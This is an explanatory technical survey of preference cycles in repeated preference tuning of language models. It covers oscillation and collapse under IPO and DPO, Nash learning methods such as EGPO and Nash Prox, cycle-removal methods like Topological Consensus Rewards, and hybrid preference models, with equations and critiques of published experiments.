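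Earlier impossibility results assumed that each player knows only its own payoffs. This result drops that assumption, so even a rule designed for one game with full knowledge of its payoffs can fail.

The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. If a rule had all three properties, the players' entire policy space would flow into a thin tube around this loop. That is impossible because the tube has a hole through the middle, and a continuous flow of this kind can't create a hole in a space that has none.

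The theorem rules out convergence that is robust to small errors, but players can still reach an equilibrium in this game. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule under which every path ends at one. The rule has no consistent measure of progress, however, because a series of arbitrarily small errors can carry the players along the loop of equilibria to a point from which the rule sends them across the middle again.

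It is also limited because a loop of equilibria is a rare coincidence, and any game without such coincidences has a rule with all three properties. But the rule in the proof is impractical because it moves straight towards an equilibrium computed in advance, and computing one probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

The problem remains when the goal is only an approximate equilibrium. If the rule must also remain fixed at every approximate equilibrium, the impossibility covers a range of games around the original one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, found numerically that the impossibility holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

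The theorem does not apply to rules that use randomness. Even a rule that jumps to random policies eventually comes close to an equilibrium, though it takes exponential time. For rules with memory, such as optimistic updates, the theorem holds only under further assumptions, and exactly which rules it covers is an open question.

The obstacle can't arise in a game built from a preference table. Such a game is two-player and zero-sum, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and the equilibria can't form a loop with an empty middle.

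## Cycling when language models are tuned repeatedly on preferences

Every preference game has methods that settle, but developers who tune language models on comparisons do not necessarily use them. Commonly, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, people or another model compare the answers, and the next version is trained on those comparisons before the process repeats. The model then competes against its own recent answers, like the self-play learners in earlier sections, and a cycle in the comparisons can keep it cycling.

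### The loop as an equation

Chen and colleagues analyzed this procedure for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. They mainly studied identity preference optimization (IPO), a tuning method that uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate against a sample of answers, minus 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from an anchor. Under the best policy, each answer's logit is its logit under the anchor plus β times its win rate against the sample. A large β means a weak penalty and a strong update.

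In a single round of tuning, the anchor and the sample are fixed. When developers repeat the process, both usually depend on the current model. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how much:

- α is how far the anchor follows the current model. At α = 0 the anchor is always the original base model, and at α = 1 it is always the latest version.
- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current model, known as on-policy samples. The rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model.

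One round of the loop is then

new logit = α × current logit + (1 − α) × base model's logit + β × win rate against the sample.

Developers do both in practice. They mix fresh answers with older data, and popular open-source training software lets them refresh the anchor during tuning. The equation is still an idealization because it assumes that every round trains to completion on unlimited comparisons. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one prompt changes its answers to others.

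### When the loop starts to cycle

Suppose that among three answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by the same margin a. Suppose also that the base model and the fixed source both give each answer probability one third. The equal mix is then a resting point, because every answer wins against it half the time.

To find out whether the loop returns to this point after a small disturbance, write the probabilities as 1/3 + x, 1/3 + y and 1/3 + z, where x, y and z are small and add up to zero. The disturbance changes A's current logit by about 3x, and it changes A's win rate by λa(y − z), because A gains from more B and loses from more C. A's new logit is therefore off by 3αx + βλa(y − z). Near the equal mix, the softmax function turns a small change in logits into a change in probability one third as large, so

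new x = αx + (βλa/3)(y − z),

and likewise for y and z. The first term shrinks the disturbance without turning it. The second is at a right angle to it, with a length of βλa/√3 times the original distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, each round multiplies the distance from the equal mix by √(α² + a²β²λ²/3), so the policy moves away if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

With a margin of 0.2 (each answer beats the next 70% of the time) and α = 0.5, the result depends on βλ:

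| βλ | α² + a²β²λ²/3 | Distance after each round | Near the equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.85 times as large | settles |
| 8 | 1.10 | 1.05 times as large | oscillates |

The threshold is βλ = 7.5, which corresponds to a penalty weight, 1/β, of about 0.13 if all the samples are on-policy. At βλ = 8, a full cycle takes about six rounds, so the model's most likely answer changes roughly every two rounds.

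A policy that leaves the equal mix in this way keeps oscillating. For α below 1, the loop's fixed points are the equilibria of a penalized game, which is strongly monotone and so has only one equilibrium, the equal mix. The policy therefore can't settle anywhere else, and it can't drift to the boundary because the base model's share of the anchor keeps the logits bounded.

If the anchor always follows the latest model (α = 1), the left side exceeds 1 for any positive βλ. The loop is then the multiplicative-weights learner from earlier, which spirals outward at every step size. A fixed anchor (α = 0) is safer, but with a = 0.2 the loop still oscillates if βλ is above about 8.7.

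Chen and colleagues derived a similar condition for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons and adds β times each score to the anchor's logit. The second term is 16 times as large in the DPO condition, because near an even contest a change of 0.01 in win rate corresponds to a change of about 0.04 in score. This lowers the threshold in the example above from βλ = 7.5 to about 1.9. DPO can't circle if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fitted scores are then the same whichever answers the developer samples, so the model's changing behavior no longer affects what it learns next.

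### Settings that settle for any preferences

The instability condition covers only small disturbances in one symmetric cycle. Chen and colleagues also proved that the policy converges from any starting point, for any table of preferences, if

α + (βλ/2)‖M‖ < 1.

Here M is the table of margins and ‖M‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof tracks how one round changes the gap between two policies' logits. The anchor term multiplies the gap by α. In the win-rate term, softmax reduces the gap to at most half its size, M stretches it by at most a factor of ‖M‖, and the update multiplies it by βλ. If α + βλ‖M‖/2 < 1, any two policies get closer every round, so they all converge to the same point.

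This condition is conservative. For the cycle with a = 0.2 and α = 0.5, it requires βλ to be below about 2.9, although small disturbances die out for values up to 7.5. The norm includes ranked margins as well as circular ones, so a table without cycles can fail the condition.

The condition also gets stricter as the number of answers grows. With K answers the norm can be as large as (K − 1)/2, so a developer who knows nothing about the preferences needs α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. At α = 0.5, βλ must be below 0.67 for four answers and below about 0.02 for a hundred, and language models can produce far more than a hundred answers. The bound is looser if most pairs of answers are exactly tied, because K − 1 can then be replaced by the largest number of other answers that any one answer is not tied with.

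A result from the previous section avoids this problem. With λ = 1, the loop's equation is the same as magnetic mirror descent with a step size of β/α and a penalty of (1 − α)/β. The guarantee that Sokota and colleagues proved for that method therefore applies here. Off-policy samples only add a constant to each answer's payoff, so the guarantee extends to smaller λ if βλ takes the place of β. Since no margin exceeds one half, the policy converges for any preferences and any number of answers if

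βλ ≤ 2√(α(1 − α)).

This allows βλ up to 1 at α = 0.5 and up to 0.6 at α = 0.9.

Both conditions are reasons to use fewer on-policy samples, but doing so has a drawback. Take the earlier table, in which A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.4 and A beats C by 0.05. If the sample contains all three answers equally often, B has the highest average win rate, so one round of IPO from an even start ranks B above A, the Condorcet winner. If the sample is mostly A, the same round ranks A first. Chen and colleagues proved that for every table with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution ranks that winner first, but that no single distribution does so for all such tables. Samples from a model that already favors the winner are closer to a distribution that works, so on-policy sampling can correct a mistake that a fixed sample would repeat in every round.

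### A test on HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested whether the loop also oscillates when preferences are less symmetric. They used HelpSteer, an Nvidia data set in which people rated models' answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and took 7,497 sets of four answers to the same prompt. For each pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in ratings into a preference probability. An answer rated one point higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one rated two points higher 88% of the time.

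This produced 118 tables with a cycle and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The researchers left out the other 2,455, which were neither.

The cycles arise because the method randomly chooses which attribute to use when comparing people's ratings of each pair of answers. If it used the same attribute for every pair in a set, the ratings would put the answers in order and there could be no cycle. A cycle appears when, for example, A is more helpful than B, B is more coherent than C, and C is more verbose than A, since the method counts a wordier answer as better. People who weigh several qualities may well have preferences like this, but the 1.6% figure (118 of 7,497) is not an estimate of how often they do.

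The researchers ran the loop's equation for 3,000 rounds on each table, starting from an equal mix of answers. They measured oscillation by the variance of each answer's probability over time, after discarding the early rounds. Averaged over the 118 cyclic tables, this variance rose with both α and βλ, as the theory predicts. At high settings it also differed a lot from table to table. One likely reason is that a fourth answer can beat all three answers in a loop, and the policy can then settle on the fourth.

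In one of their examples, the policy keeps oscillating at α = 0.45 and βλ = 8. They say it also oscillates with the same table at α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, but at those settings the policy converges for any preferences. It would oscillate with βλ = 4, so 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4.

As with IPO, raising β or λ increased the oscillation in DPO, but changing α made little difference. A fixed anchor may therefore reduce oscillation less in DPO than the analysis of IPO suggests.

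Chen and colleagues also repeated some runs with tables estimated from only five comparisons per pair. The same patterns appeared, but where the oscillation was strong, its timing and size varied from one estimated table to the next. Averaging those runs partly cancelled the swings, so an average over several training runs can look steady even if every run is cycling. Using so few comparisons can also change the cycle itself. With five comparisons, the estimated direction of a 73% preference is wrong about one time in eight, so a loop of three such preferences survives in only about two thirds of the estimated tables.

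All of these runs simulate an equation with four fixed answers. They show that the update can oscillate on tables built from real ratings, but the experiment did not train a language model to see whether its answers cycle.

### Collapse when there is no cycle

Without a cycle, the same loop can go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose there are only two answers and 60% of people prefer A to B. A's average win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's whatever the sample, so each round adds 0.1β to the difference between their logits. The anchor keeps a fraction α of the difference from earlier rounds. If the base model chooses both equally, the difference approaches 0.1β/(1 − α). With β = 4, this gives:

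| α | Logit difference in the long run | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | grows by 0.4 per round | approaches 100% |

The preference is the same mild 60/40 split in all three rows. Only the anchor's movement makes the model almost never give the answer that 40% of people prefer.

Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of answers if preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighbors in the ranking do equally well against every opponent. For α below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the best one's share approaches 100% as βλ/(1 − α) grows. At α = 1, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, falls to zero, so it ends up always choosing the same answer.

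In the simulations on the 4,924 strongly transitive tables, the average final entropy dropped to nearly zero as α and βλ increased. Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, but when they varied λ separately, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy with both IPO and DPO. On-policy sampling has no effect in the two-answer example.

Collapse is the form of convergence that the earlier result about Condorcet winners guarantees. A collapsed policy has zero variance, so it shows no oscillation by that measure. But the model loses variety, which matters if the minority's preference is a matter of taste. Removing cycles from the comparisons, the subject of the next section, can therefore replace oscillation with collapse unless the developer also weakens the update or holds the anchor back.

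### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach is Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. It leaves the cycles in the data and looks for the equilibrium of the preference game. This equilibrium is the von Neumann winner, the policy that wins at least half the time against any other.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes the version of the game that most of this work uses, in which each player is also penalized by μ times its KL divergence from a reference model. With on-policy samples, the tuning loop's resting point is the equilibrium of this game with μ = (1 − α)/β. Nash learning therefore has the same target policy as the loop, but its methods differ in how reliably they reach it.

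The last iterate needs to reach the equilibrium, because playing the time average would mean storing and running every past version of the language model. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, has a last-iterate guarantee for the penalized game, but with a fixed step size the guarantee leaves an error that grows with the ratio of the step size to the penalty. Three later methods improve on this guarantee.

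**Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO)** applies the extragradient method from the previous section to the penalized game, using the win rates against the trial policy for the real step. In the three-answer example with α = 0.5 and βλ = 8, an ordinary round multiplies the distance from the equal mix by 1.05, while the same round with a trial step multiplies it by 0.58.

Zhou and colleagues proved that each step of EGPO shrinks the distance to the penalized equilibrium by a constant factor. EGPO needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of an equilibrium of the original game. Noise in the win rates doesn't change the speed of convergence, but it leaves an error inversely proportional to the square of the penalty, so halving the penalty can quadruple the error.

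The proof covers policies with a separate logit for every answer. For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the update as a gradient step on a form of the IPO loss, which avoids solving a separate optimization problem in every round. But the equivalence is exact only if pairs of answers are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, nearly all of which would be gibberish for a language model.

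**Nash Prox** comes from Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from online IPO, in which the model takes one gradient step at a time on fresh comparisons instead of training each round to completion. Online IPO is equivalent to plain self-play on the penalized game. Their proof that its last iterate converges requires a strong enough penalty. It isn't clear whether that strength is necessary for neural networks or only for the proof, because magnetic mirror descent converges at any positive penalty for policies with a separate logit per answer, if the steps are small enough.

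They keep the reference model as one anchor and add a second that moves to each new point where the policy settles, as in regularized Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepNash. The penalty for moving away from the second anchor makes the game in each round easier to solve. It doesn't bias the result, because it vanishes once the policy stops moving. If this penalty is ten times as strong as the one for the reference model and the model solves every game exactly, the proof guarantees that the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by about 5% each time the second anchor moves.

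With this outer loop, the last iterate converges even when the original penalty is weak. The proof requires the policy's parameters to be well behaved, which holds for softmax tables but is hard to check for a large network. Nash Prox itself is a simpler approximation that uses a moving average of the network's parameters as the second anchor, and the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

**Optimistic multiplicative weights** drops the penalty and uses the optimistic steps described earlier, so it can converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that after an initial period in which the policy may oscillate, its distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires a step size below 1/(2L), where L is the largest margin, and an equilibrium that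 gives every answer a positive probability. Earlier work assumed a unique equilibrium instead.

The three circular dice satisfy this assumption, but adding the all-10 die or any other Condorcet winner breaks it. The assumption also fails if a single answer loses to all the others, and a language model can produce any number of such answers. The guarantee applies when every answer has positive probability in the equilibrium, which is where plain learners circle, but few real prompts would qualify if every possible answer counts.

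The initial period could be long. The proven upper bound on its length can grow with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For ten equally likely answers, that factor alone is a million, although the researchers believe the true time is much shorter. They also cite a result that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to converge in some games with only two options per player.

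| Method | Where the last iterate goes | What the proof requires | Tested on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | penalized equilibrium, or near the original one with a weak penalty | a separate logit for each answer | yes |
| Nash Prox (proof for the version with an explicit outer loop) | penalized equilibrium, even with a weak penalty | well-behaved parameters | yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | an equilibrium of the original game | an equilibrium that uses every answer | no |

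### How the three methods did in experiments

Each method has some support from simulated games, but the rankings depend on who set up the comparison. Chen, Zhou and colleagues generated random preference tables with 10 options for policies stored as tables and 100 options for neural networks. In the smaller games, optimistic multiplicative weights kept approaching equilibrium at a steady rate, while the penalized methods, including EGPO, stopped at a distance from equilibrium that depended on their penalty of 0.001. The optimistic method also did best in the larger games. Three other methods, which must solve an inner optimization problem each round, failed to converge when given ten steps to solve it. Most of these games were built to have an equilibrium that uses every option, which favors the optimistic method.

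Tiapkin and colleagues used a game in which the preferences changed with a randomly drawn context, so a network had to learn a different mix for each context. They measured how much each policy lost to its best opponent in the penalized game, averaged over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox did best, and online DPO diverged. The other methods, including EGPO, improved unevenly and sometimes got worse. EGPO's trial step guarantees convergence for policies with a separate logit per answer, but it did not keep progress steady in this game.

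The same researchers then tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, using comparisons from a 2-billion-parameter model. A separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. On prompts held out from training, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, both with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. It won 94.3% against the model before preference tuning.

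The gain over online IPO is fairly good evidence that the second anchor helps, since the two methods otherwise differ little. It is much weaker evidence that the second anchor stopped a cycle. Online DPO, which diverged in the simulated game, won 52.8% of comparisons against online IPO here, so the problem that dominated the simulation apparently mattered less in the language model. The win rates also compare only finished models, and the second anchor could improve the finished model even if there was no cycle to stop.

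When Zhou and colleagues tuned language models with each method for the same number of passes through the data, EGPO, too, had higher win rates than competing methods. There is no direct comparison between EGPO and Nash Prox on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Chen, Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try optimistic multiplicative weights on a language model.

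## Removing cycles from comparison data before training

Developers can remove cycles from comparison data before training, so that the learner is trained only on a ranking, whereas Nash learning accepts cyclic comparisons. Whether removing the cycles corrects or distorts the data depends on where they came from.

### Telling noise from a real cycle

The earlier calculation for options that win 60% of the time works for any error rate. If a judge gets each comparison wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, three options with a true ranking form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε). This is 9% for a judge that errs 10% of the time, and it peaks at 25% when the judge guesses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are ubiquitous among nearly equal options. A judge also comes closest to guessing on these options.

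A judge who never makes a mistake can also have cyclic preferences. A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, can produce a cycle in the same way as Condorcet's three voters. The cycle will then reappear every time the judge compares the same answers.

Repeating the comparisons and taking the majority verdict on each pair distinguishes the two cases. The table shows the chance that the majority verdicts on three options form a cycle. In the right-hand column, each individual verdict comes from a randomly chosen member of Condorcet's population.

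| Verdicts per pair | Ranked options, 10% errors | Condorcet's population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 50% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | 76% |

With more verdicts, cycles due to noise disappear and real ones become clearer, but only if the mistakes are independent. A language model that favors whichever answer comes first may repeat the same mistake 15 times, so researchers also need to swap the order of the answers and vary the wording of the question. Even a cycle that remains after these checks may appear only in the judge's verdicts, not in the human preferences they are supposed to predict.

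Some evidence suggests that cycles in language models' choices are more than noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random errors around a single ranking could explain them, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. The inconsistencies remained after controls for the system prompt, the order of the options and their labels. One of its data sets, Moral Machine, consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Several considerations compete in such dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to judging whether a program works.

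In data from groups of people, whether a cycle is noise or real depends on whose preferences count. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that when at least three people rank the answers, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. In its model, each person draws a random ranking by choosing answer i first with probability proportional to a weight λ_i, then choosing from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked.

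Under this model, a random person ranks i above j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preferences of a very large population contain no cycles. The theorem's cycles arise because the number of people stays fixed while the number of answers grows. These cycles are sampling noise if the people are a sample of the public, but they are real if the developer wants to satisfy those particular people.

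### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than human annotators. Three studies counted how often such judges' choices contradict each other. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used sets of three long answers to the same question. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used sets of ten answers to math and programming problems.

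| Judge | Material | Answers per set | Sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | long answers | 3 | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | long answers | 3 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | long answers | 3 | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | RewardBench 2 | 4 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RewardBench 2 | 4 | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | math | 10 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | programming | 10 | 64% |

These rates can't be compared across set sizes, because larger sets offer many more chances for a cycle. A judge that errs independently 2% of the time creates a cycle in 2% of sets of three, 6% of sets of four and 52% of sets of ten. The 64% for programming therefore doesn't imply a much worse judge than the 5% for RewardBench 2. Many of the programming cycles may also be harmless, since two programs that both work are equally good and a judge that has to choose between them can only guess.

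A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, the judge in most of their experiments, disagreed with the benchmark's correct choice in 14.3% of comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. If the mistakes were independent, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. Most of the mistakes must therefore fit some consistent but wrong ranking, and removing cycles can't correct them.

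The judge's instructions also affect the cycle rate. When Liu and colleagues told the judge to declare a tie when in doubt, the rate fell to 2.3%, but accuracy on the remaining comparisons fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

### What a Bradley–Terry reward model does with a cycle

The standard recipe for preference tuning already removes cycles, because a Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, and that the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting scores put A first and B and C level:

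| | In the data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% |
| A beats C | 40% | 60% |

The model reverses the preference between A and C. The developer's only sign of this is that the training loss is higher than it would be for a model that could represent the cycle.

The result also depends on which pairs people compared. With the three circular dice, if the data omit comparisons between C and A, the remaining comparisons fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. The model then predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, although C wins 56% of the time.

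A different kind of reward model would not solve the problem. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* requires only that the reward be higher for y than for y′ whenever a majority prefers y, with no formula linking rewards to probabilities. It proves that, without ties, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. If they contain none, any rewards that decrease down the preference order will work.

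The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this reward. In the earlier acyclic table where B has the highest score but loses to A, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons also ranks B first.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu and colleagues remove cycles explicitly, during training. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), works on a group of answers that the current model has written to the same prompt:

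1. **Build a graph.** The judge compares every pair of answers. Each comparison adds an arrow from the winner to the loser, and ties add no arrow.
2. **Order the answers greedily.** Answers that no remaining answer beats go to the front, and answers that beat no remaining answer go to the back. If there are none of either kind, the answer with the most wins minus losses among those remaining goes next at the front.
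3. **Drop backward arrows.** These are the arrows from an answer to one placed ahead of it. The remaining graph is acyclic.
4. **Score by net wins.** Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining graph.

The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the true order of five answers is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge makes one mistake by preferring E to B:

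| Answer | Beats | Net wins before | Net wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 4 |
| B | C, D | 0 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 0 | 0 |
| D | E | −2 | −2 |
| E | B | −2 | −3 |

TCR drops the arrow from E to B, which breaks the ties between B and C and between D and E. But this result depends on which answer the program happens to take after A. B and C each have one more win than loss among the remaining answers, so it could take either. If it takes C first, it drops the correct arrow from B to C and at least one other.

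#### When the wrong comparison stands out

We can expect TCR to find mistakes because they tend to appear in more cycles than correct comparisons do. Suppose each comparison is right with probability p, and the judge wrongly prefers a low-ranked answer to a high-ranked one. Every answer between them in the true order forms a cycle with this mistake if its comparisons with both are right, which has probability p². A correct comparison forms a cycle with a given third answer with probability at most p(1 − p), since at least one of the other two comparisons must be wrong. In large groups, the worst mistakes therefore appear in at least about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct comparisons, or four times as many at p = 0.8.

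Liu and colleagues checked this in simulations with eight to 12 answers and p between 0.7 and 0.9. On average, 85% of the arrows the method dropped were mistakes, compared with 20% of all arrows. The share of dropped arrows that were mistakes was 76% with eight answers and 92% with 12. These simulations assume that a true order exists, so they can't show whether real judges' cycles are noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may discard valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

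The method has much less information to work with in small groups. With four answers and one mistake, a cycle appears only if the mistake is in one of the three pairs that are not neighbors in the true order. If the mistake is between the first and third answers or between the second and fourth, the result is a cycle of three comparisons that the method cannot tell apart, so a program that breaks ties at random removes a correct comparison two times in three. If the mistake is between the first and last answers, the mistaken comparison is the only one whose removal breaks every cycle.

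#### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tuned two models on 1,000 user prompts, with five training runs per method. Their main test was Arena-Hard, in which another language model compares the tuned model's answers with a fixed baseline's answers to the same difficult prompts. The table gives average win rates and standard deviations across runs, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
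|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Win rate within the group | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo rating within the group | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

TCR leads the best alternative by 0.9 points on the larger model and 0.6 on the smaller one. With five runs each, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.7 and 0.6, so chance could easily explain either lead. TCR gets some further support from having the best average rank across the seven scores reported for each model, and the highest Arena-Hard score with each of four different instructions to the judge.

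There is reason to doubt that removing cycles caused the gains. If a group has no cycle, TCR drops nothing, and its rewards match those from win rates after the training algorithm standardizes them, unless the two methods count ties differently. With groups of four and a cycle rate of 6.7%, the two methods would differ on only about one group in 15.

The other reason involves HodgeRank, which splits margins into ranked and circular parts. When the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to net wins, so they too should give the same standardized rewards as win rates, apart from ties. Yet Qwen3-14B scored 52.5 with HodgeRank and 51.6 with win rates. That gap is as large as TCR's lead over Elo and must come from chance or the treatment of ties.

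The benchmark is another source of uncertainty. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that a judge with cyclic preferences can rank models differently depending on which baseline they are compared with.

Liu and colleagues measured only the quality of finished models. They did not report how much the policy or its rewards varied during training, although their subtitle refers to "stable" training. In their results, the spread between runs was no smaller with TCR than with win rates.

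TCR also can't reliably stop a policy from following a real cycle, because it processes one group of answers at a time. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the model currently answers A most of the time and C occasionally. A group with only these two answers has no cycle, so TCR rewards C. Once C is common, groups of C and B reward B, and then groups of B and A reward A. TCR can detect the cycle only when all three answers appear in the same group. The training procedure also resets the anchor to the latest model at the start of each iteration. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of repeated tuning, an anchor that always follows the latest model makes the policy spiral outward at any update strength.

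### Other ways to obtain an acyclic data set

**Discarding comparisons.** Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, clean the data for training a judge. They treat the comparisons for each prompt as a graph and discard those that create cycles, about a fifth of the data.

Human annotators also checked the result. They agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons and 52.6% of the rest. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 51.2% of the discarded comparisons and 80.6% of the rest. This is good evidence that the method finds unreliable labels. A judge trained on the remaining data was also more consistent.

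Low agreement between annotators is weaker evidence that the discarded cycles were noise, because people also disagree when their tastes differ. Condorcet's cycle arises from such differences, and two random members of the population in his example agree on a given pair only five times in nine. To distinguish noise from differing tastes, each annotator would have to judge the same pairs repeatedly.

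Hu and colleagues combine the verdicts of several language models before removing cycles, so each arrow has a weight that reflects how strongly the judges favored the winner. The method uses the same greedy ordering as TCR, but tries to minimize the total weight of the arrows it drops. The weights give it a basis for choosing which arrow to drop from a loop of three, where TCR's ordering produces only ties.

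If the judges err independently and are each right more than half the time, the method provably recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The guarantee is loose, however. For ten strictly ordered answers and judges that err 10% of the time, it requires at least 94 judges for a 95% chance of recovering that order. Language models also tend to share biases, such as a preference for long answers, and adding judges with the same bias doesn't cancel it.

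In their experiments, three small models chose the best of ten answers that a larger model had written. Averaged over five benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of the three judges alone | 52.7 |
| Three judges, majority vote | 53.7 |
| Three judges, combined graph with cycles | 54.9 |
| Three judges, combined graph without cycles | 56.1 |

Removing cycles from the combined graph added 1.2 points and also improved the average score of every judge tested alone. This supports removing cycles to pick a good answer, especially in math and programming, where answers are right or wrong. It is little evidence about oscillation, because choosing among ten finished answers involves no repeated learning.

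**Starting from an order.** GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Pairs*, has no cycles to remove. It sorts the answers to each prompt into layers, for example by how many tests a program passes, and trains the model to prefer each answer to all those in lower layers. If s_i is answer i's score under DPO, its loss is

−s_i + log(sum of e^(s_k) over answer i and all answers in lower layers).

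GraphDPO doesn't compare answers in the same layer, so the model doesn't learn from arbitrary choices between equally good answers. It did better than ordinary DPO on two sets of math problems and one of programming problems. A program can check the answers in all three sets, so the order comes from the task. For questions of taste, someone would first have to decide on the order, because GraphDPO doesn't provide one.

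### Modeling the cycles instead

A preference model can also keep the cycles and represent them separately. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose a hybrid model in which the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are

r_i − r_j + c_ij.

Here r_i is an ordinary score, and c_ij is a circular term that the model computes from a vector for each answer. In the simplest version, each vector is a direction on a circle, and c_ij is proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next.

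An earlier model used only the circular term. With a single circle, it can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats all its members. An answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a circle. The hybrid model can give the dominant answer a high score. The earlier model can also represent this case with a second circle, although Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed number of circles is enough for every cycle. Their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, so it doesn't rule out other vectors.

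To test the models, they built artificial preferences from UltraFeedback, a data set that rates answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked three answers and compared each pair on a different quality, chosen so that the first answer beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. They then added a fourth answer that beat all three.

Half of the six comparisons involve the dominant answer, so accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognize it, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than the purely circular model with two circles and ended with higher accuracy. With one circle, the circular model failed to learn the cycle. A model that used only scores could get at most five of the six comparisons right, since any ranking contradicts at least one comparison in the cycle.

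This shows that a model can learn both cycles and a ranking from data that contains both. It doesn't show how often human preferences contain both, because the researchers created the cycles by changing which quality they used to compare each pair.

The gains on ordinary data were small. With Gemma-2B as the base model, the best hybrid model chose the right answer on RewardBench 2 57.6% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the circular model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, which requires only a ranking, so an improvement need not come from representing cycles. The hybrid's two parts were also not cleanly separate, because the circular term contains ranking information unless the vectors average to zero, and they did not in a trained model that the researchers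 checked.

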